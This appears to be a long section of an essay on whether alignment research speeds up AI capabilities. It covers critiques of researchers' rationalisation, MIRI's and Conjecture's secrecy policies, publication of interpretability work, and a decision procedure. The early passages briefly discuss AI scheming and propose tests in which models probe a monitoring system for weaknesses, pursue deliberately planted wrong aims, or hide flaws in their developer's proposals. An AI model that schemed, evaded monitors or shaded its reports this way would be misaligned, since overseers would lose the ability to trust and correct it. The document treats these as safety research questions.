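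The post that williawa criticises, *A basic case for differentially accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities*, considers this possibility. It calls scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but predicts that better reasoning will speed up safety work more than it speeds up scheming. There is little evidence yet for either side's view. A researcher who measured only how much the training sped up AI development would miss this disagreement.

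### Results that would change people's minds

The critic would accept an example of someone improving a narrow ability in a language model where no more general mechanism could be put to other uses. A team could look for one by training one copy of a model on philosophical arguments and a second on the same amount of unrelated text, and leaving a third unchanged. It would then test all three on conceptual reasoning and on choosing AI experiments. If the philosophy copy gained 10 points on the conceptual reasoning index but chose experiments no better than the others, the critic should worry less about transfer. The team would also have to check whether applying the same method to examples from AI research made a model better at choosing experiments, because the critic fears that the method will spread as well as the skill.

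A large improvement in choosing experiments would count against the supporter's view of transfer, but it might not change the supporter's decision, because the supporter says companies would have improved that skill anyway. A better test of the supporter's case would be to have the three copies look for weaknesses in a monitoring system. If the philosophy copy found many more than the other two, the training would have advanced an ability that the supporter agrees is dangerous and that companies weren't going to supply.

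To test williawa's objection, the team could deliberately give a model several slightly wrong aims, then check whether philosophical training makes the model pursue them more consistently across unrelated tasks. The objection would be much weaker if the model's behaviour remained as inconsistent as before, or if the model identified and reported the wrong aims.

Trust is the hardest to test because people can't easily check the work. One test is to give the model alignment proposals whose flaws experts have found but never published, including some proposals that its developer would like to be sound. A model that reasons better should find more of the flaws. If it finds more in everyone's proposals except its developer's, it has the skill that Greenblatt and Stastny want but not the honesty they also require.

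## Guarding against a self-serving answer

People can also miss flaws in their employer's proposals that they would notice in anyone else's. Researchers who estimate how much their own technique sped up AI often have a salary, friends and a reputation that depend on the answer, and the estimate is uncertain enough to allow wishful thinking. Suppose a researcher believes that others would have found the technique 3 to 24 months later, and that it speeds up progress by 1 to 10 per cent. By the formula for time saved, it brings dangerous AI forward by 1 to 66 days. If 1,000 people work on safety, they lose between about 2.5 and 180 person-years of work. A researcher could honestly defend any figure in that range, so one who wants to keep their job will tend to favour the low end.

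### Ngo's argument

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers did this for a decade. They shared the goal of advancing alignment relative to capabilities, but in his account it stayed in the background until effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, became influential in the field. Researchers then began to justify each project directly by its expected consequences. But the future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which a favourite project helps. Ngo compares such arguments to those of an investor who says the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts.

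Ngo says colleagues rarely objected, because they feared criticising powerful people in public and preferred to treat bad arguments as honest mistakes. He includes himself among them. While writing the essay, he reread an old post on the lack of criticism of AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 described similar caution in the comments. The company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism and to talk about benefits such as better healthcare. Changing this took months of internal argument. The resistance came from middle managers rather than senior leaders, which suggests that a company can discourage criticism without its leaders ordering it.

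Ngo doubts that he or anyone else can reliably calculate whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, so he doesn't claim to know that it was. His complaint is about trust, because he thinks people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, which he calls "pessimization", shouldn't have much power.

### Documents, memories and a retraction

Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, so part of the history he gives is firsthand. The rest comes from papers, blog posts and two books, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

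| Company | Project | Safety reason | Ngo's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scaling up its early GPT models | People could discuss human values with a strong enough model | Hao's book, which quotes Amodei from 2019 |
| OpenAI | WebGPT | A model that looks things up will be more honest | His memory of Schulman's explanation |
| OpenAI | Faster algorithms | Less spare computing power would remain for a sudden jump later | His memory of a conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a blog post by Altman |
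| DeepMind | Large language models | They are a safer route to advanced AI than agents trained by reinforcement learning | His memory, though he has forgotten who said it first |
| Anthropic | A general-purpose assistant | Researchers could finally tackle alignment directly | The company's 2021 paper |

The evidence is thinnest for ChatGPT. Ngo calls its launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, but he doesn't clearly remember how the team justified it. He assumes they thought someone else would do it anyway.

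The books aren't always reliable either. Mallaby lists Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving confirmed that he wrote a memo at OpenAI in early 2019 arguing that language is enough to reach human-level AI. The memo shows that he expected language models to become powerful, but not why he wanted to build them.

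A general difficulty with Ngo's case is that a document can show that someone gave a safety reason, but not whether they believed it. Ngo therefore looks for inconsistencies. Altman had argued that faster algorithms would use up spare hardware, and Ngo stopped believing him after hearing that he planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Ngo also notes that people at all three companies called language models safer than reinforcement learning, then applied reinforcement learning to them. This second inconsistency is weaker, because someone could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error but accept a short round of human feedback on a model that already imitates people.

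Ngo has retracted his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describes how language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. One commenter pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo said he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author.

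Ngo conceded a little on RLHF too. Commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky had liked OpenAI's follow-up paper on summaries because it measured how the method breaks down when pushed too far. Ngo called this surprising and said it might move him slightly towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. If one of the field's most severe pessimists saw merit in the work, a bad outcome is weak evidence that the researchers were deceiving themselves.

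Christiano, Irving, Amodei and Leike don't seem to have answered in the comments, but Marks did. He said that he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself, so if those choices made things worse, he should change course. But he wanted Ngo to count the benefits as well as the harms. He thought AI could easily have turned out worse, for example by writing no readable reasoning or by using its present abilities to cause much more havoc. Ngo replied that such comparisons are too hard to make reliably.

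Another participant asked how Ngo could then show that people were rationalising. Ngo said he couldn't prove that the harms clearly outweighed the benefits, so he relied on how lopsided the arguments were and how little they changed after events such as ChatGPT's launch. He proposed that the community treat any appeal to a hard-to-evaluate counterfactual as rationalisation by default, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. The participant thought this would rule out too many good plans and demand too much conformity.

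The participant's objection is persuasive. Under Ngo's rule, most researchers couldn't estimate their counterfactual impact, but they would still have to decide what to work on. It would be more useful to require researchers to use the same counterfactual for a project's benefits and its harms. One commenter called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to claim credit for the benefits while excusing the harms as inevitable.

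### Irving's account of working in a laboratory

In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving describes facing the same problem when he worked in industry. He often agreed with the arguments for doing safety work in companies, but he felt uneasy relying on them. He found it "a personal relief" to move to the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), where he was confident his work was good overall.

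He writes that most people at the companies mean well, but that the market constantly pushes them to put speed before caution. He told TIME that even if labs want to put safety first, "they are not in a position where that's easy to do". In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he left the institute two years later, he said his reasons for joining still held.

Unease is a weak guide to whether a project is harmful, because some people feel it about harmless work and others get used to things that should bother them. But a researcher who finds the arguments for a project convincing and still feels relieved at the thought of leaving has reason to ask someone else to check those arguments.

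In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that researchers at a laboratory overrate their own projects when they tell themselves that nobody else is pursuing their agenda, so they must stay. He suggested that they "blur" this picture and see themselves as one of many safety researchers, whose colleagues would pick up part of their work if they left. He also called it "convenient" that the heads of AI companies see no point in slowing down alone, though he conceded that their argument has some force. The same suspicion applies to Irving, who urged researchers to leave the companies while recruiting for Resolution, the research organisation he had co-founded. These arguments can still be correct, but they deserve an extra check because they suit the people making them.

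### Ngo's remedies

Ngo advises researchers to choose as if they were deciding for many people in their position, because others may copy them and people who share their reasoning will tend to reach the same conclusion. In the earlier example of three safety-minded teams about to introduce the same technique, the first team delays the danger by 8 days if it holds back alone, but all three delay it by 66 days if they hold back together. Under Ngo's rule, each team would use the 66-day figure.

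The rule doesn't always favour caution. One commenter argued that if everyone who worried about AI refused to build it, only people who didn't worry would be left to do so. Another pointed out that this argument used Ngo's own principle to reach the opposite conclusion. The result depends on who counts as being in the same position, so a researcher should name that group before doing the calculation.

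Ngo also wants people to publish the beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say so when events prove them wrong or they change their minds. He gives the example of Amodei, who he says at first intended Anthropic not to advance the frontier of capabilities. Ngo argues that if Amodei had discussed that intention publicly, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company changed its strategy. He prefers statements by individuals because no particular person is accountable for a group statement.

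He thinks that improving the world sometimes means giving up money, prestige or power. He sees criticising powerful people, when few others do, as much better evidence of integrity than giving to charity.

Jan Kulveit of ACS, the Prague group that kept quiet about giving models something like pen and paper, replied that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". His example was Daniel Kokotajlo, whom people admire for leaving OpenAI and warning about its risks. Kulveit argued that a wiser Kokotajlo might never have joined, but then hardly anyone would have noticed him. ACS has since found more funding and is growing, though Kulveit doesn't think this changes the general point.

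Kulveit doubts that most people can keep making such sacrifices. In his experience, they seldom decide to do harm for money. Their beliefs shift until the well-paid choice seems harmless or even helpful, and intelligent people produce better justifications. He would rather change what the field rewards, but rewarding restraint is difficult because anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea. A reader suggested recording harm instead, much as governments tax pollution.

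Ngo answered that a small community could learn to respect people who turn down jobs, even if the whole field can't. He also acknowledged that he was recommending sacrifice after gaining money and prestige at OpenAI. Another commenter observed that his criticisms had won him a lot of approval, so he might be following incentives too.

### Pressure in the other direction

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that investors, journals and the press reward new capabilities much more than alignment, so people will find arguments for advancing capabilities faster. A single group can also go ahead without anyone else's agreement. Suppose ten teams consider the same harmful project, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent. Conjecture therefore wants an overwhelming case before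 anyone advances capabilities for the sake of safety.

Rohin Shah replied that this didn't match his experience at DeepMind or at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. He expected many alignment researchers to feel the opposite pressures, including discomfort about contributing to a disaster and the higher status their friends give to safety work. That status affected him, as did the wish to do something important. Another participant had named easier funding, prestige and wishful thinking as pulls towards capabilities work. Shah said none affected him much, except perhaps wishful thinking. He also thought people had put far more effort into persuading safety researchers to be cautious than to advance capabilities.

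Conjecture answered that alignment researchers are part of the wider world, and that many work at AI companies or have friends who do. Shah agreed that peers matter a great deal, but thought the safety community influenced its members much more than outsiders did, since those members took the risk of catastrophe seriously while most of the world thought it silly.

Both pressures exist, and they vary between social circles. One commenter on *What just happened?* complained that the community gives far more respect to people who have worked at AI companies. Habryka replied that among people around him, such work is "a pretty big hit to your reputation", especially if it was on capabilities. A researcher in his circle could choose the 66-day estimate for the same bad reason that an AI company employee chooses the one-day estimate.

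Too much caution also has drawbacks. Christiano warned that safety researchers who avoid many useful topics crowd into the remaining ones. Marks adds that researchers who avoid questions about capabilities have trouble doing good science, because the same investigation often raises questions about both capabilities and safety. Holding back may also achieve little. Someone who pressed the research group EleutherAI not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting now doubts that this made a difference and isn't sure they would do it again.

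### A prediction, a critic and a stopping condition

The medical-chatbot team can guard against both kinds of bias by writing down a dated prediction before it starts work and sending a copy to someone outside the team. The prediction should cover outcomes that people will be able to observe, such as whether the chatbot became better at programming, whether a trading firm adopted the method, and whether other safety researchers built on it within 18 months. It should not cover when others would have invented the method, because nobody can find that out once the team has published it.

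Christiano's work on RLHF shows how it could help to write down in advance what would change your mind. He had expected debate to give interesting results with the Curie model, which turned out to be far too small. If he had written beforehand that a failure with Curie would make him reconsider the value of starting early on RLHF, that failure would have prompted a review while he could still change his plans.

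An outside critic is useful because colleagues are a biased sample. Irving describes an "evaporative cooling effect" in beliefs about whether good behaviour in today's models will carry over to stronger ones. A group can grow more confident when its doubters leave, just as a liquid cools when its fastest molecules evaporate. Suppose five of ten researchers think a project has an 80 per cent chance of doing more good than harm, and the other five say 40 per cent. If three of the doubters resign, the average rises from 60 to 69 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the project.

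Marks, who works at Anthropic, advises people choosing a job to talk to someone who doesn't work for an AI developer, because developers' staff may select favourable evidence or overstate the good their company does. Irving consulted many people before joining the institute, and all but one favoured the move.

The team could ask two critics, one who would benefit if the project went ahead and one whose friends would approve if it stopped. Before seeing the team's figures, each critic should estimate how soon others would find the method and how much it would speed up progress. If the team expects others to find the method in three months and both critics say a year, the team should explain the difference or use the longer figure.

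A stopping condition is a result, chosen in advance, that would end the project. The medical-chatbot team might agree to stop if, after six months, the chatbot's scores on unrelated tasks have risen by more than five points while the gap between its confidence and its accuracy has hardly narrowed. Without such a rule, the team could decide afterwards that the unrelated gains had been its goal from the start. The team also needs a condition for resuming work that it stopped out of caution. It might resume, for example, if both critics estimate that the method would bring dangerous AI forward by less than a day. Someone whose job doesn't depend on the project should decide whether either condition has been met.

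## Deciding whether to pursue, publish or withhold the work

Once the medical-chatbot team has an estimate that its critics accept, it still has to choose whether to carry on, narrow the project, change what it releases, share the results with a few people, delay, or stop.

Continuing the work makes sense if the safety gained outweighs the time lost even on the critics' less favourable figures. But a team should not treat that decision as final, because a method can make small models worse and large ones better, as FLAN did. A team that tested its method on a small model needs a new estimate before using it on a large one.

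To narrow the project, the team would keep the part that prevents the failure and drop the part that others want for different reasons. For example, it might train the chatbot to be less certain about drug doses without developing a general method for calibrating any model. Narrowing the project achieves little if a reader can easily see how to apply the method elsewhere.

Guest and colleagues recommend that funders consult outside experts and ask people to look for ways a project could backfire. A funder could also require applicants to show that their technique improves safety when general ability is held constant. That would exclude work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable overall.

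Stopping the work avoids the harm and frees the team for other projects, but it gives up the safety benefit and does little to delay capabilities if another group is about to publish. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thinks people usually shouldn't start work that they would have to keep secret. Kosoy acknowledges that the work's implications sometimes become clear only later, and that dangerous knowledge can still do more good than harm if it stays contained.

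### Releasing less, or releasing it later

The team could publish the questions that expose overconfidence and withhold the training method. Hospitals could then test any chatbot before buying it. But developers can train a model on published tests until it passes them, and it may still be overconfident on other questions, so some researchers want to keep a few safety tests unpublished.

In a discussion Kosoy started, one participant suggested that researchers could put a paper online under a pseudonym and not advertise it, since few people would notice it among so many AI papers. Another participant replied that software for comparing writing styles might later identify the author, which would attract the attention the author had tried to avoid.

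Attempts at secrecy have backfired like this before. In 1979 the US Department of Energy tried to stop a magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced much of it together from public sources, including an encyclopaedia. The department rarely reacted to such disclosures, so people took its objection as a sign that he was at least partly right.

Publication can't be undone, so delaying it keeps both options open. One alignment researcher holds back ideas that every route to advanced AI would need, reasoning that someone else will eventually publish any that are correct, after which the researcher can work on them openly, and that nothing is lost by keeping quiet about the wrong ones. This works only if the researcher has other useful things to do in the meantime. If several years of alignment work depend on an idea, waiting for someone else to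 publish it could leave too little time for that work.

### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness.

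MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explains that the group was looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, but couldn't predict whether its results would also help capabilities. MIRI said a result might resemble interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper bound for every calculation, so users know how large a rounding error could be, but doesn't make any calculation faster. MIRI would want to publish a discovery like that as widely as possible. A result might also resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself but was central to the invention of systems that can. A discovery of that kind might speed up AI years later, in ways nobody had foreseen.

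Fear of advancing capabilities was only one of MIRI's reasons for its new rule on withholding work. MIRI also thought its half-finished ideas would be of little use to outsiders, and explaining them took time. Its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The new rule let them tell a colleague about an idea first and consider its dangers before telling anyone else.

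MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get outside feedback and attract donors, but to speed up its research overall. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the new directions. *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, a summary on LessWrong, quotes Nate Soares as saying that these directions had "largely failed". MIRI had enough funding to skip that winter's fundraiser, so a lack of money was not the cause. It later put policy and communications ahead of research.

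Secrecy made MIRI's failure less useful, because outsiders couldn't look for the mistake or avoid repeating it. But secrecy didn't necessarily cause the failure, since MIRI had described the work as "blue sky" research, which often fails when done openly too.

### A shared policy, and a problem with ratios

Kosoy wanted alignment researchers to agree on common guidelines, because separate groups can each act sensibly and still produce a bad outcome together. One participant objected that alignment researchers shouldn't write these guidelines without the wider AI community. Kosoy replied that the results should be kept from that wider community.

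One idea in the discussion was to rate a result by how practical and surprising it is, and by how much progress it makes towards each missing ingredient of very powerful AI. But other people who read a list of missing ingredients would learn what to work on. The guidelines might therefore have to be secret, which would make them hard to debate or spread.

Another participant proposed publishing a result only if its ratio of alignment to capabilities progress is better than that of all future research. In practice, a team might compare its result with the rest of the field, which can be misleading.

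If the field in the earlier example is on course for 20 units of safety when the danger arrives in ten years, a careful team that adds 1 unit of safety a year and no capabilities raises the total to 30. The team then makes an unusual discovery worth 1.1 units of safety and 5 of capabilities. Its ratio of safety to capabilities is 0.22, higher than the field's 0.2. But publishing it brings the danger half a year closer, so the field loses 1 unit of safety and the team loses 0.5, and the total falls to 29.6. A team whose usual work adds more safety each year loses more when the danger comes sooner, so an exception needs a higher ratio to be worth publishing.

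The ratio can also mislead if progress depends partly on luck. If alignment is on course to be solved too late, researchers need an unexpectedly good run of results. A result with an average ratio leaves less time for that to happen, so it does harm even though it doesn't change the average.

### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

Kosoy and others commented on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading, and the company applied the term to anything that would bring advanced AI sooner. The policy classed each project as secret (known only to named individuals), private (known to certain groups) or public.

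Conjecture argued that secrets should be shared only with named individuals, because if each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21 per cent. The company considered it hazardous even to reveal that it was using a published technique to train networks faster, because this might draw attention to the technique.

The policy made it easier to make a project secret than to make one public. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and Connor Leahy, the chief executive, had to justify a refusal. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If 30 members each independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, they would all agree only 4 per cent of the time.

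One reader of Conjecture's policy worried that a project could finish two months late because its members were waiting for permission to consult someone. Another complained that the policy gave five examples of hazardous information but no way to judge a new idea. Conjecture also warned that secrecy was emotionally hard on employees, since many of them socialised mainly with colleagues and mostly talked about work, and it offered them two people to confide in.

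A researcher who had worked at Conjecture later proposed a much stricter test. People should call an idea hazardous only if there is strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper and works in large systems, and if it is also largely unknown in the field and has no particular value for safety. Another alignment researcher objected to the requirement that it work in large systems. If dangerous AI needs a new design, an early component of that design may do nothing for today's models, just as rocket fuel would not improve an aeroplane. The requirement that the idea be unknown is easier to defend, because it would have spared people like Janus from holding back ideas that others had already described.

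### Whether to publish interpretability research

In 2023 researchers debated whether similar caution should apply to interpretability research as a whole. According to a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, the debate began partly because the H3 architecture had drawn on interpretability findings.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* concludes that whether to publish depends on the particular result. It recommends showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely. Fundamental insights into how networks function carry the most risk, tools for detecting a concept inside a model carry less, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little. The post also warns that a few publications probably account for most of the harm and benefit, so a record of harmless papers is little evidence that a more important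 one will be harmless.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, cared more about which research people choose to do. In a statement included in the post, he said that a project too harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without improving anyone's understanding of models, but he considered tracking every indirect effect too hard and too paralysing. He wanted a large field that valued understanding and didn't give the highest status to people who made models better. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, takes nearly the opposite position and calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement.

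James Payor argued in the comments that too much was already public. He thought well-known interpretability papers did harm by inspiring work such as Hyena, because it is easier to improve a network than to understand it. He preferred invitation-only workshops.

Another commenter, quoting an earlier argument, replied that this treats interpretability as a search for one great insight. If interpretability depends instead on good software, thousands of people have to use the tools, complain about them and fix them. On this argument, it is worth risking that capabilities arrive six months sooner to get a world in which everyone can easily look inside their models.

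Each argument has some force for a different kind of work. A tool that improves through use loses most of its value if only ten people have it, but ten people are enough to build on a theoretical insight. The field's record so far is only mildly reassuring. One contributor to the post thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it wasn't yet good enough to do much for anything. If so, interpretability will become riskier as it becomes more useful.

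Soares would have liked a large community that shares its research internally and promises not to use it to advance capabilities, but he said this would take "magic coordination powers". A smaller version is more realistic, and Guest and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes could help groups working on AI risk exchange sensitive findings.

### Where to do the work

Researchers at an AI company have less control over who gets a technique, because their employer gets it first. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He admitted that he had spent years believing whatever allowed him to continue the research he loved.

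Bengio conceded that company staff have far more information and resources than the public, which is one reason to stay. Another is that a company may hire fewer alignment researchers once its worried staff have left. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes people who feel trapped between taking part in enormous harm and giving up their place to someone less conscientious. Benton chose to join the independent evaluator METR because he doubted that governments would restrain AI while only the companies could see how advanced it was.

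People can also object without leaving. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, important staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. But Coxon had seen other colleagues accept the race as inevitable and concentrate on making their own work safe.

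Bengio's advice deserves the same extra check as Irving's, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that needs researchers. Still, a researcher can compare jobs by estimating how much of the work would get done without her. Suppose she would do 5 person-years' worth of safety work at a company, and her replacement would do 4. Outside, she would do 3 that nobody else would do. Leaving then loses 1 person-year of safety work and gains 3. If her replacement would do only 1, leaving loses 4 and she should stay, unless her work there also speeds up capabilities enough to change the result. Anyone who stays to influence the company should write down what they hope to change, and check a year later whether they have argued for it.

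### A one-page procedure

1. Write down the safety gained and the time lost as ranges, both in person-years of safety work. Where you can't explain why your figures differ from your critics', use theirs.
2. If even the lowest gain exceeds the highest loss, carry on. Estimate again before you use a larger model.
3. If even the highest gain is smaller than the lowest loss, stop. Record what would make you resume.
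4. If the ranges overlap, try to separate the part that prevents the failure from the part that others want. If you can, drop the second part and return to step 1.
5. If you can't separate them, ask whether someone else is likely to publish the method within a year. If so, wait for them, unless safety researchers need it sooner.
6. Otherwise, list the people who must have the method for it to make AI safer. If the list is short, share it only with them, record who knows, and set a date to review the secrecy. If the method needs thousands of users, ask a critic with no stake in the project to choose between publishing and stopping.
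7. Before any public release, ask an outsider whether developers could train against it, and whether it would help capabilities researchers without helping anyone make AI safer.
8. Check that your employer will respect the decision. If it would use the method anyway, do the work somewhere else or don't do it.
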